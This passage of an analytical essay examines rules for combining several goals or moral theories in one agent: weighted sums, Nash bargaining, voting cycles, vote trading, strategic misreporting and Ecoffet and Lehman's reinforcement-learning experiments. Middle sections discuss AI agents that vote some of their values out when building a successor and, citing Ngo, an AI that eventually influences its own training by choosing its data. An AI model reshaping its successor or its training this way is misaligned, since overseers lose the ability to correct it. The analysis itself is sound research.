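In some cases, however, the Nash rule chooses such a gamble and the weighted sum does not. Suppose the alternative is a certain outcome of (9.5, 2), the weights are equal and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The certain outcome has a weighted sum of 5.75, compared with 5 for the gamble. But its Nash product is √(9.5 × 2) ≈ 4.36, also compared with 5 for the gamble, so the Nash rule takes the gamble. Half the time, both theories end up with 0, which is worse on each than the certain outcome. The gamble was not dominated in advance, because its expected value on the second theory was 5, compared with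 2 for the certain outcome.

The agent could avoid such gambles by taking the logarithm of each possible outcome's utilities before averaging over the coin toss. But it would then refuse any gamble with any chance of (0, 0), even if the only alternative was a certain (0.01, 0.01). Both theories would prefer most of those gambles to the certain outcome, so the agent would usually be choosing a dominated option.

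### Scales that change between decisions

In a single decision, the weighted sum, the Nash rule and the Borda rule can't select an option if another available option is better for every component. Such outcomes arise when the agent reaches its result in several steps.

Lockhart's rule gives every theory the same range of value in each decision. According to Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Sepielli showed that this rule can require an agent to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory the agent finds plausible. This happens because the rule compares the same two theories at different rates in different decisions.

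An invented case shows how this works. The forest planner now gives timber and wildlife equal weights, and must make separate decisions about two valleys:

| Valley | Option | Timber utility | Wildlife utility | Weighted total after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| North | B | 0 | 60 | 0.30 |
| North | C | 11 | −40 | 0.30 |
| South | D | 0 | 10 | 0.45 |
| South | E | 60 | 0 | 0.30 |
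| South | F | −40 | 11 | 0.30 |

In the north, timber has a range of 11 and wildlife has a range of 100, so one unit of timber counts as much as about nine units of wildlife. In the south, the rate is reversed. The planner therefore chooses A and D, giving up 60 units of wildlife for 10 of timber in the north and 60 units of timber for 10 of wildlife in the south. Each goal gets a total of 10, although B and E would have given each 60.

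Ignoring dominated options doesn't help, because neither valley has any. Narrow variance normalisation also selects A and D, so the objection applies to the method that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour. No fixed exchange rate between timber and wildlife could lead to both choices, because A beats B only if a unit of timber is worth more than six units of wildlife, and D beats E only if a unit of wildlife is worth more than six units of timber.

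Sepielli suggested, without endorsing it, equalising each theory's range over all conceivable options instead. This would fix the exchange rate, but as he noted, it doesn't work for theories with no highest or lowest value. Tarsney points out that these theories include most forms of consequentialism.

### Whoever sets the order of the votes

An agent can also reach a dominated outcome within one decision if it compares its options two at a time. Suppose a planner must divide 90 hectares of forest among three equally weighted goals: timber, wildlife and recreation. Each goal favours plans that give it more land. The planner starts with an equal division and holds a series of votes, each between the current plan and one alternative.

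| Plan | Timber | Wildlife | Recreation | Goals in favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| After vote 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Timber, wildlife |
| After vote 2 | 0 | 45 | 5 | Wildlife, recreation |
| After vote 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Timber, recreation |

Every change has majority support, but after three votes every goal has less land than it started with, and 75 hectares are unused. If the planner then proposes 88 hectares for timber and one for each of the other goals, timber and wildlife vote in favour. The result isn't dominated, but it is terrible for two of the three goals, so a final check for dominated options would not be enough to protect the agent.

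*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that this problem is very general. It considers majority votes over options that vary in several dimensions, and assumes only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters share the same preferences in any region. Majority cycles then generally extend across the whole space, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. Whoever sets the agenda can reach nearly every option, including ones that every voter likes less than some alternative.

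The theorem doesn't apply to the original forest planner, because timber has a weight of 0.6 and wins every vote. It also doesn't apply when the options lie along one dimension and each component's utility has a single peak. In that case, as the essay *Agenda Manipulation* explains, the median voter's favourite wins. If the only question were how many hectares to log, the order of the votes wouldn't matter.

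McKelvey's theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a vote is much easier to move towards the centre of the space than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end somewhere near the centre.

The hectare example also assumes that each goal votes based only on the two plans being compared. Recreation might have voted against the last change if it had foreseen the fourth vote. But foresight doesn't always prevent bad results. *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (2018) finds that strategic voters who vote one after another can elect a dominated option under plurality voting with a fixed tie-breaking rule, even when there are only three options.

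A person with several moral theories has to consider the options in some order. Even without a chairman who wants a particular result, an accidental order can produce the same outcome as one a malicious chairman would choose.

### Trades that leave every trader worse off

Newberry and Ord's delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, used a counterexample to show that such trades can also lead to a dominated outcome. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, give the numbers.

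Three voters decide on six proposals by majority vote. Each proposal has two supporters and one opponent. Each voter gains 3 from each of two proposals, gains 2 from each of two others, and loses 4 from each of the remaining two. If no one trades votes, all six proposals pass and each voter gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4 = 2.

Any two voters can improve on this for themselves by trading votes. Voter 2 votes against a proposal that is worth 2 to her and −4 to voter 3. In return, voter 3 votes against a proposal that is worth 2 to voter 3 and −4 to voter 2. Both proposals fail, so each trader gives up 2 and avoids a loss of 4, for a net gain of 2. But each proposal was worth 3 to voter 1, who loses 6.

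| Stage | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade benefits both traders, but once each pair has traded, all the proposals have failed and everyone is worse off than at the start. A voter can't avoid this by refusing to trade. If voter 1 refuses, the other two can still trade and leave voter 1 with −4. Riker and Brams conclude that occasional vote trading is probably beneficial, but that systematic trading can hurt everyone.

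The problem remains under the imagined lottery in Newberry and Ord's parliament, where each proposal's chance of passing equals its share of the votes. Each of these trades lowers two proposals' chances from 2/3 to 1/3. The two traders each gain 2/3 in expected utility, and the third voter loses 2. After all three trades, everyone's expected utility has fallen from 4/3 to 2/3.

Allowing larger groups to trade can help. Casella and Macé describe a proof that, if groups of any size can trade, there is always a sequence of trades that leads to a stable result that isn't dominated. A stable result can't be dominated because, if every voter preferred another result, they could all agree to trade for it. But the proof shows only that such a sequence exists. In the example, the three voters could agree to undo all their trades, and any two of them would then have a reason to start again. The proof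 also assumes that voters consider only the immediate effect of a trade. If they look further ahead, there may be no stable result.

This is a reason for a moral parliament to negotiate one agreement among all its delegates instead of letting pairs make separate deals. For example, if an agreement maximises the Nash product over all six proposals, no other available agreement is better for every voter.

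### Unusual winners in very large option sets

An agent that votes on each part of a plan separately can end up with a plan that none of its goals favours. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show that when people vote separately for each of several offices, the winning combination may be one that no voter chose. Suppose an agent has three goals and enough money for two of three forest projects, and each goal favours a different pair. Each project then has the support of two goals, so all three pass. The money runs out before any project is finished, which every goal ranks as the worst outcome.

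Voting on whole plans avoids this mistake, but the winner may still be an unusual hybrid. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 plans whose timber and wildlife utilities are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The best plan for timber is no more likely than any other to be good for wildlife. The plan with the highest equally weighted sum is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above average for both goals. With a million plans, the figure rises to about 3.4.

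Few plans score highly on two unrelated goals, so the winner probably combines features that rarely occur together. The more plans the planner searches, the rarer the winning combination tends to be. Newberry and Ord's claim that the weighted sum is poor at finding compromises holds when options lie along a line between two extremes, but a large and varied option set usually contains a compromise that even a weighted sum will select.

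The winning plan is unusual, but it really is much better than average for both goals if the utility functions include everything that matters. The danger is that they may omit something. For example, if neither goal takes the water supply into account, a plan might produce plenty of timber and protect the birds by draining a lake that supplies a nearby village.

Even then, the effect depends on how the omitted factor relates to the others. If the water supply is independent of the combined timber and wildlife score, the winning plan's expected water supply is average. If their correlation is −0.5 and all the quantities are normally distributed, the expected supply is about 1.6 standard deviations below average with 1,000 plans and 2.4 below with a million, so a larger search harms the village more. This harm outweighs the gains for timber and wildlife only if a standard deviation of water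 supply matters more than twice as much as a standard deviation of the combined score.

These figures follow from the assumptions about how utilities are distributed, and it is only a conjecture that real option sets behave this way. For example, harm might appear only in extreme plans, so that a very large search would be unsafe even if a moderate one were safe. A planner who suspects that the utility functions are incomplete therefore has a reason to examine an unusual winning plan more closely than a familiar one, especially after a very large search.

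## Would a capable agent keep such a rule?

An agent that can search a million forest plans may also be able to rewrite its own rules or build a more capable agent to take over its work. It could then use its rule for combining goals to adopt a different rule.

### Voting other goals out

Two MIRIx workshops in Boston, sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered an AI that decides by votes among several value systems. Suppose the AI is about to build a successor, and one proposed design includes only some of those value systems. The included ones will vote for the design and the excluded ones against it, so a majority can permanently remove the minority. Participants called this the problem of ensemble stability, and none of the voting rules they tried reliably prevented it.

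The agent could have a special rule for building successors, but the rule would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes. If a majority within the existing agent always votes together, the effect is nearly the same as building a new agent that serves only the majority.

Suppose the forest planner has three goals: timber with a weight of 0.40, wildlife with 0.35 and recreation with 0.25. Each goal votes for as much control over later decisions as it can get. Under plurality voting, timber and wildlife can approve a successor that excludes recreation by 75 votes to 25. But if they keep their relative weights, timber will have 53% of the votes in the new agent and can win every later vote, including one to remove wildlife. If wildlife foresees this, it should vote against the successor. The same is true of the goal with less weight in any other pair, so all three goals remain in the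 agent.

This protection is fragile. If the three weights were equal, neither goal in a pair could outvote the other, and any two goals would gain by removing the third. Timber and wildlife could also vote for a successor that gives each of them a fixed share instead of a vote, which would remove wildlife's reason to oppose the change.

Proportional chances voting removes most of the incentive to exclude anyone. If timber and wildlife vote together, they have a 75% chance of getting their successor, in which timber would have 53% of the control. Timber's expected share is 0.75 × 0.53 = 0.40, the same as in a successor that includes all three goals. The inclusive successor is better for a goal that benefits from having some influence over every decision. But in Newberry and Ord's parliament the lottery is only a pretence, and the option with the most votes wins. If timber and wildlife have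 even a slight reason to exclude recreation, they outvote it 75 to 25 and the successor leaves it out.

The goals could agree in advance never to vote to exclude one another. But a goal may reject this agreement if it expects to be able to exclude the others first.

Under the Nash rule, the result depends on the disagreement point. If failed talks would leave every goal with nothing, any successor that gives recreation no control has a Nash product of zero, and the solution divides control 40:35:25. If timber and wildlife could go ahead without recreation, the disagreement point is about (0.53, 0.47, 0), which leaves no control to bargain over, so recreation gets none. Nash's original problem had only two parties, so two parties could not make a deal that excluded a third.

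A weighted sum with fixed scales doesn't have this problem. The agent rates possible successors by the same sum it uses for everything else, so it can't do better than a successor that maximises that sum.

### Tossing the coin again

A Nash agent also has trouble keeping to its own decisions. In the original forest example, the planner prefers a 60:40 gamble between logging and a reserve to either outcome for certain, which violates Independence. Suppose it takes the gamble and logging wins. Logging has a Nash product of zero, while gambling again has a product of 0.51. If the planner applies its rule again with the same disagreement point, it will gamble again, whatever the last result was.

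Someone could exploit this by charging for tosses. If each fee lowers each goal's utility by 0.01, the total available to the two goals falls by 0.02 per toss. The planner would pay for 49 more tosses, and the fees would use up 98% of the possible gain.

The planner could avoid this by handing control to the winning goal. If the coin favours timber, the planner builds a successor that cares only about timber and so would not toss again. Before the toss, this plan has the same expected utility for each goal as the gamble. The planner would then have used the Nash rule once, to choose a goal at random, and become an ordinary utility maximiser.

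### Garrabrant's case against Independence

Garrabrant accepts that the Nash rule violates Independence and rejects the axiom. His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. The following numbers fit the story:

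| City | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston. But they have to plan before they know about the job. A plan to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come has expected utilities of 1.2 for Alice and 8.2 for Bob, with a product of 9.84. With Boston as the fallback, the utilities are 1 and 8.6, and the product is 8.6. Atlanta gives the higher product because Bob already does so well if the offer comes, so they choose it as the fallback.

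A critic might expect to make money from them. Once they learn that there is no offer, someone proposes to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they accept, they end up with Boston, the fallback they rejected, minus a penny.

Garrabrant replies that they would refuse. They still take into account how well Bob would have done if the offer had come, so they see Atlanta as his side of a fair bargain. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts. Garrabrant applies this even to bargains that the couple never discussed but would have made if they had thought of them. He thinks one person can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences the same way.

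This answers the objection that the agent can be exploited, as long as the agent reliably sticks to its plan. The same policy stops the forest planner from tossing its coin again. This policy is a form of resolute choice, so Gustafsson's objection that an agent's first plan shouldn't govern its later decisions applies here too.

Other critics see the couple's rule as a procedure, like a constitution, rather than a preference. They accept that people may have good reasons to adopt an inefficient procedure, such as a lack of trust, but object to presenting it as a new kind of rationality. They cite Harsanyi's theorem, under which only a weighted sum of its members' utilities can serve as a group's preferences. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, since Bob also has several goals. The theorem can't settle this because it assumes that the group's preferences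 satisfy Independence, which is the point in dispute.

Describing the outcomes more finely can also restore Independence. "Atlanta after a missed offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" could count as different outcomes with different utilities. The couple then maximises expected utility in the usual way. But if any past possibility can change an outcome's utility, Independence rules out very little.

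A third criticism is that Alice and Bob could both do better with insurance, in which Bob compensates Alice for moving to Boston if the offer doesn't come. Garrabrant assumes that no efficient payment is possible, which is more plausible for a choice of home than for a small purchase.

### Choosing a leader at random

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who models agents as coalitions of subagents, has debated whether such coalitions would last. A critic suggested that subagents who bargain by the Nash rule might pick a leader at random. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is usually far from the Pareto frontier. He conceded that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes become dictatorships, but argued that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. Another reader answered that democracies have been dominant only since about the 18th century and may not stay so.

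Ngo's point about the frontier is right when there are gains from trade between the goals. Jenny, who had to make one choice about killing and another about charity, could score 9 on both of her theories by compromising. A random leader would score 10 on one theory and −10 on the other, so the expected score on each would be 0. But maximising an equally weighted sum of the scores also leads to the compromise, so the bargain could be to become a single utility maximiser that serves both theories. If all the best options lie on a straight line, as in the original forest example, a random leader does as well on average as a compromise. Ngo's reply is therefore an argument against random leaders, but it doesn't show that a coalition would keep bargaining.

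Sometimes a coin toss is the best deal available. Wei Dai imagined two AIs, one that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and one that wants the same for staples. They can't both succeed. If they merge into an agent that adds their utilities with equal weights, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal will refuse to merge. Both might instead agree to toss a coin and create a successor that serves only the winner.

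### Betting influence on predictions

So far the components have agreed about the facts. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights can fail when the components disagree about them. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

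If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it always gives everything to the same person. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

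Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, with each person's prospects judged by that person's own beliefs, exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, for some starting weights that the agent updates as it observes the world. The agent calculates each person's expected utility using that person's beliefs, and multiplies each starting weight by the probability those beliefs gave to everything it has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20.

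If the components have the same beliefs, their weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Critch (2017) derived an earlier version in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and pointed out that existing algorithms for machines with several objectives did not allow for different beliefs.

The weights can shift drastically. Suppose one bureau gives each of a series of independent events a 60% chance, the other gives each 50%, and 60% of them happen. If the bureaus start with equal weights, the better forecaster has 88% of the weight after 100 events and outweighs the other by more than 500 million to one after 1,000. A component with slightly worse forecasts can therefore lose nearly all its influence, however important its goal is. Each component accepts this in advance because it expects its own forecasts to be better.

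The result has little bearing on a person who is unsure about morality, because that person has one set of beliefs about ordinary facts and most moral theories don't predict what anyone will observe. For a divided agent, the result depends on further assumptions. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. They don't cover cases where the parties keep some control over the agent, which they leave for future work. If Bob can still switch the robot off when he sees a red cake, he has a reason to do so.

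### Lying about goals

These arguments also assume that the components' utilities are known, but a real bureau can misreport its own. Suppose mixed use is worth 0.65 to both the timber bureau and the wildlife bureau, and the planner uses a range-normalised sum with weights of 0.6 for timber and 0.4 for wildlife. If both bureaus are honest, mixed use beats logging by 0.65 to 0.6. If the timber bureau claims that mixed use is worth only 0.5 to it, the total for mixed use drops to 0.56 and the planner logs everything. If the wildlife bureau responds by overstating how much it values mixed use, the timber bureau can claim that mixed use is worthless. Logging then has a total of 0.6, and no other option can score above 0.4. Any component with more than half the weight can win this way, so the rule turns into majority voting.

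The best-known general result about such lies is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Endriss (2017), in *Strategic Manipulation*, states it for rules that turn voters' rankings of at least three options into a choice. Only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions:

- The rule always selects exactly one option.
- Every option wins under some combination of rankings.
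- No voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, since a majority vote between them gives no component a reason to misreport its preference. It also doesn't cover rules that use chance. Under the random dictator rule, naming a false favourite can only make a component worse off.

A broader theorem by Gibbard covers rules that use more information than rankings, such as scores. If a rule doesn't use chance and has more than two possible outcomes and no dictator, some participant's best report will depend on what the others report. The theorem applies to weighted sums of reported utilities and to a Nash product without lotteries. Neither theorem shows that lying is always easy or common. A component needs to know something about the other reports to lie well, although the timber bureau needed to know very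 little.

### Coalitional agency

In the essay *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo asks how an AI's goals would develop as it becomes more intelligent. Many writers expect its goals to become simpler until it maximises one thing. Ngo suggests that existing goals could protect themselves by bargaining, so that even a goal with little sophistication keeps influence that it secured early. The argument has three assumptions, and Ngo raises a difficulty for each:

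- Goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. It is already controversial whether whole AI systems understand their situation, and the claim is more speculative for their parts.
- Goals bargain with a general drive to make the agent's goals more systematic, and the outcome affects how they change. But training may change a neural network whether or not its goals agree. Ngo replies that an AI could eventually influence its training, for example by choosing the data.
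- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect how strong each goal's position is and how easily goals can make binding agreements. It is unclear what would make an agreement binding when nobody outside the agent enforces it.

Ngo tentatively answers the last difficulty by arguing that an agent that breaks its past commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones. This gives the agent some reason to be loyal to earlier versions of itself. But a later version may know far more than the one that made the promise, and keeping the promise may now require giving up a great deal.

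In 2025 Ngo added the requirement that the coalition's rule be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following it honestly. A weighted sum fails this requirement because subagents can gain by lying about their utilities. It also never requires sharing when returns are constant, as with James's donation. Two subagents could toss a coin to decide who gets everything, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the deal.

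Ngo suggests that subagents should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision. Some of the procedures he lists fall outside the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such as voting between two options or choosing a subagent at random for each decision. Each subagent could also take sole charge of one type of decision, though this can leave all of them worse off than a joint plan would. For larger agents, Ngo proposes markets to combine predictions, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values.

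Another of Ngo's examples is cake-cutting, where one person cuts and the other chooses. This guarantees the cutter half the cake by her own valuation, but it isn't fully incentive-compatible. If she knows the other person wants only the icing, she can cut a thin slice with slightly more than half the icing and keep the rest.

Some readers object that capable agents would still merge into a utility maximiser, because they would want a point on the Pareto frontier and could reach any such point by maximising some weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss if there are ties. Ngo replies that merging may require one party to trust another with complete power. One proposed solution is for both parties to watch a new agent being built and then transfer their resources to it. Ngo thinks this works only if they can read the new agent's goals in its code, which they can't do with a neural network.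 A party could also change its own goals before the merger to get better terms, for example by making itself furious at any small share of the cake.

The critic who suggested random leaders also doubts that capable agents need subagents. A simple chess engine has a fixed way of scoring positions and no subagents, and strong game-playing systems don't look much like coalitions. Ngo expects coalitions to matter for agents that are still forming new concepts, because a subagent with a rough rule of thumb can then object to a clever plan that it can't fully analyse. He agrees that the two views converge for an agent that plans almost perfectly, but he thinks such an agent would be well beyond superintelligence. Neither side has a precise theory, and Ngo describes his own ideas as speculative.

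### When every part gains from joining

Ngo's work with Lee and Kondor is more precise, but it uses a narrower idea of a goal. Their model treats a neural network's subagents as probability distributions with logarithmic utilities, and combines them by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is an outcome, each β is a weight, and the network rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula resembles the weighted Nash product, but the agent samples an outcome from the pooled distribution instead of taking the one with the highest product. Many neural networks do an equivalent calculation when they add up scores for each possible output and convert the totals into probabilities.

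Lee and colleagues say that a subagent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. An invented case shows how two subagents can both gain:

| Outcome | Timber subagent | Wildlife subagent | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Mixed use | 70% | 70% | 95.3% |
| Full reserve | 0.1% | 29.9% | 2.4% |

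Each subagent nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the pool concentrates on mixed use. Each subagent's expected utility rises from about −0.62 to −0.53.

Lee and colleagues prove that such gains for everyone are impossible with only two outcomes. The pooled probability always lies between those of the two subagents. At least one subagent would gain only if the probability moved further from the other's, but pooling moves it closer, so that subagent loses. With three or more outcomes, any number of subagents can all gain if their distributions are compatible, but some sets of subagents can't all gain under any weights.

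They also show that linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, can never benefit one subagent without harming another. Linear pooling is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen subagent decide, so this result supports Ngo's view that random leaders are wasteful.

The comparison depends on what a subagent would do alone. In the table, the timber subagent ranks mixed use highest but would pick it only 70% of the time. If it always picked mixed use, its utility would be −0.36, which is better than it gets from the pool. The theorems therefore apply to subagents that sample from their preferences, as language models often do, and much less to subagents that maximise.

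A coalition that benefits all its members can still leave parts of them worse off. If a member is made up of subagents, replacing it with those subagents at matching weights leaves the pool unchanged. But Lee and colleagues prove that the member can gain from joining while one of its subagents loses. For example, if the timber bureau benefits from a merger but its softwood division doesn't, the division has a reason to resist the deal.

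Changing the weights can also have side effects. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful persona in a language model while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. In the theory, a large enough increase must be offset by less weight on similar personas or more weight on opposing ones. Lee and colleagues suggest this could explain why training a model to be helpful sometimes makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. They caution that the theory's components need not correspond to identifiable parts of a real network.

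Even when every part gains, the group may not act as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* treats a group as a single agent if a simpler causal model, with one decision-maker instead of several, still describes the group's behaviour correctly. In one example, two agents with a shared utility function fail this test if they both settle on 0.

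## What happened when these rules were built and tested?

Few people have built agents that combine several goals by these rules. Ecoffet and Lehman describe the first substantial attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021; preprint 2020). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and gave the agent a separate reward function for each moral theory.

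The agent moves around a small grid with a runaway trolley. If it does nothing, the trolley hits between 1 and 10 people. If it reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's first rule, Nash voting, makes each theory a player with its own neural network and a fixed budget of votes. At every step, each player casts votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Casting votes uses up a player's budget, which has to last the whole episode. Each network learns to vote in the way that gets its own theory the best result.

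Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It doesn't use the Nash product, so it doesn't multiply gains and has no disagreement point. An option with the highest Nash product can't be Pareto-dominated, but a Nash equilibrium can be.

In the basic dilemma, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Neither player had any reason to save votes, so each spent its whole budget on its favourite action. Stakes began to matter when an episode contained two dilemmas and the players didn't know how many people the second would involve. They then saved votes in the first dilemma if little was at stake.

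A harder version, the double trolley problem, has a compromise option:

| Option | Utilitarian | Duty-based |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

When X is 10, diverting the trolley is 89% of the way from the worst option to the best for the utilitarian theory and 75% for the duty-based one. Nash voting still never chose it, apart from minor artefacts, because the theory with more credence could outvote the other and did not have to settle for its own second choice.

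The agent did sometimes compromise when the players trained without knowing which theory their opponent held. Ecoffet and Lehman added a third theory, under which diverting the trolley was the worst option, and assigned theories to the players at random. As a result, a player couldn't counter its opponent's votes exactly. Newberry and Ord's parliament also relies on ignorance to produce compromises, though its delegates are instead mistaken about the voting rule.

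### Variance voting

The second rule, variance voting, does not involve strategic voting. For each action, the agent calculates the total utility it can expect under each theory if it takes that action and then keeps following the combined rule. It scales these totals so that their average variance across the situations it meets is the same for every theory, then adds them up, weighted by its credence in each theory. Philosophers had proposed variance normalisation for single decisions, and this rule extends it to sequences of actions.

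Variance voting chose the compromise in the double trolley problem when the credences were similar, and chose it more often as X rose. It also responded to stakes in the basic dilemma, because it sets its scale across many episodes with different values of X.

In a simplified version with one choice per episode, the utilitarian theory's spread over the whole range of X is about 5.2 times the duty-based theory's. With equal credences, the agent therefore diverts the trolley once X passes about 6.2. If the designers had let X run up to 100, the threshold would have been about 58. Whether the agent treats a case as high-stakes thus depends on which cases its designers included in training.

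Ecoffet and Lehman also tested the effect of adding an option that neither theory would choose, a "doomsday" action with a utility of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the duty-based one. The agent never took this action, but in many cases it now did nothing where it had previously diverted the trolley. In the simplified version with X at 10, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 78%. Nash voting did not have this problem.

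The scale also depends on the agent's behaviour, which can create a loop. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's examples, two theories with equal credence favour different paths. Whichever path the agent takes, the next choice makes less difference to utility under the theory that opposed that path than under the theory that favoured it. The opposing theory's average variance therefore falls below the other's, normalisation scales up the opposing theory's utilities, and the agent switches paths. The same then happens in reverse, so the agent never settles on one path.

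Another experiment shows why each theory's estimates must take the other theory into account. The agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. A standard learning method calculated the utilitarian estimate as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, so the utilitarian theory voted strongly for the lie. The duty-based theory then often won the vote on pushing, so the agent had lied but did not push the man. The duty-based theory rates this outcome as worse than doing nothing, and the utilitarian theory rates it as no better. Basing the estimates on what the agent would actually do next almost eliminated this mistake.

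Ecoffet and Lehman rejected the random dictator partly because an agent acts so often. If the agent draws a new dictator at every step, and a theory with 0.1% of its credence favors pressing a catastrophic button, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps.

### From a grid to a capable agent

These experiments were very small. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting often failed to settle, and in unstable cases Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they judged to best represent the equilibrium.

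We can still learn about larger agents from a failure on a grid if its cause doesn't depend on size. A more capable player in the basic dilemma would have the same reason to spend its whole budget, and the doomsday action distorts the scale through simple arithmetic. The compromises that came from not knowing the opponent are less likely to carry over to larger agents, since a capable player might work out whom it faces.

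Variance voting's successes are also weak evidence about capable agents. The designers wrote every utility function by hand and fixed the credences, and no theory's preferences could be misreported. The agent couldn't build a successor or search through millions of plans, so the experiments don't test the problems that arise when an agent can do either.

### Training on several rewards

Developers who train one model on several rewards face the same problem of scale, even when no moral theory is involved. A common method samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while another rates style from 0 to 10:

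| Answer | Correct | Style | Plain sum | Sum after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.55 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.34 |

D, which is stylish but wrong, has the highest plain sum of rewards. If the developer first rescales each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group, B ranks first.

This is narrow variance normalisation with the sampled answers as the option set, so it has the same weaknesses. For example, if all the answers had style scores between 7.00 and 7.01, those differences would count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

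Developers can also use bargaining to choose each change to the model's parameters. Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. In 2022 Aviv Navon and colleagues proposed choosing the change that maximizes the Nash product of the gains, with no change as the disagreement point. If two gradients are at right angles and one is 100 times as long as the other, a step of fixed length along their sum gives the reward with the shorter gradient only 1% of its largest possible gain, while a Nash step of the same length gives both rewards 71% of theirs.

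But this method chooses each training step separately, so it can't trade a loss in one reward now for a larger gain in the same reward later. As a result, the final model can depend on where training started.

### Credences that depend on context

*Accounting for Context*, the source of the earlier two-room robot example, proposes changing the weights to suit the situation. A small robot with little time can't predict distant consequences well, so the paper lowers the robot's credence in utilitarian evaluations that depend on such predictions. The adjustment for a single theory can differ between actions.

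As a result, the robot can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In the paper's example, the robot can save a supply of insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room:

| Theory | Left: credence | Left: utility | Right: credence | Right: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

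Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argues that the robot's choice isn't necessarily a fault.

Another difficulty is that adding a constant to a theory's utilities can now change the choice. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. The method therefore needs a meaningful zero point for every theory. The paper proves its results mathematically and doesn't test them on a robot.

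### Parliaments of language models

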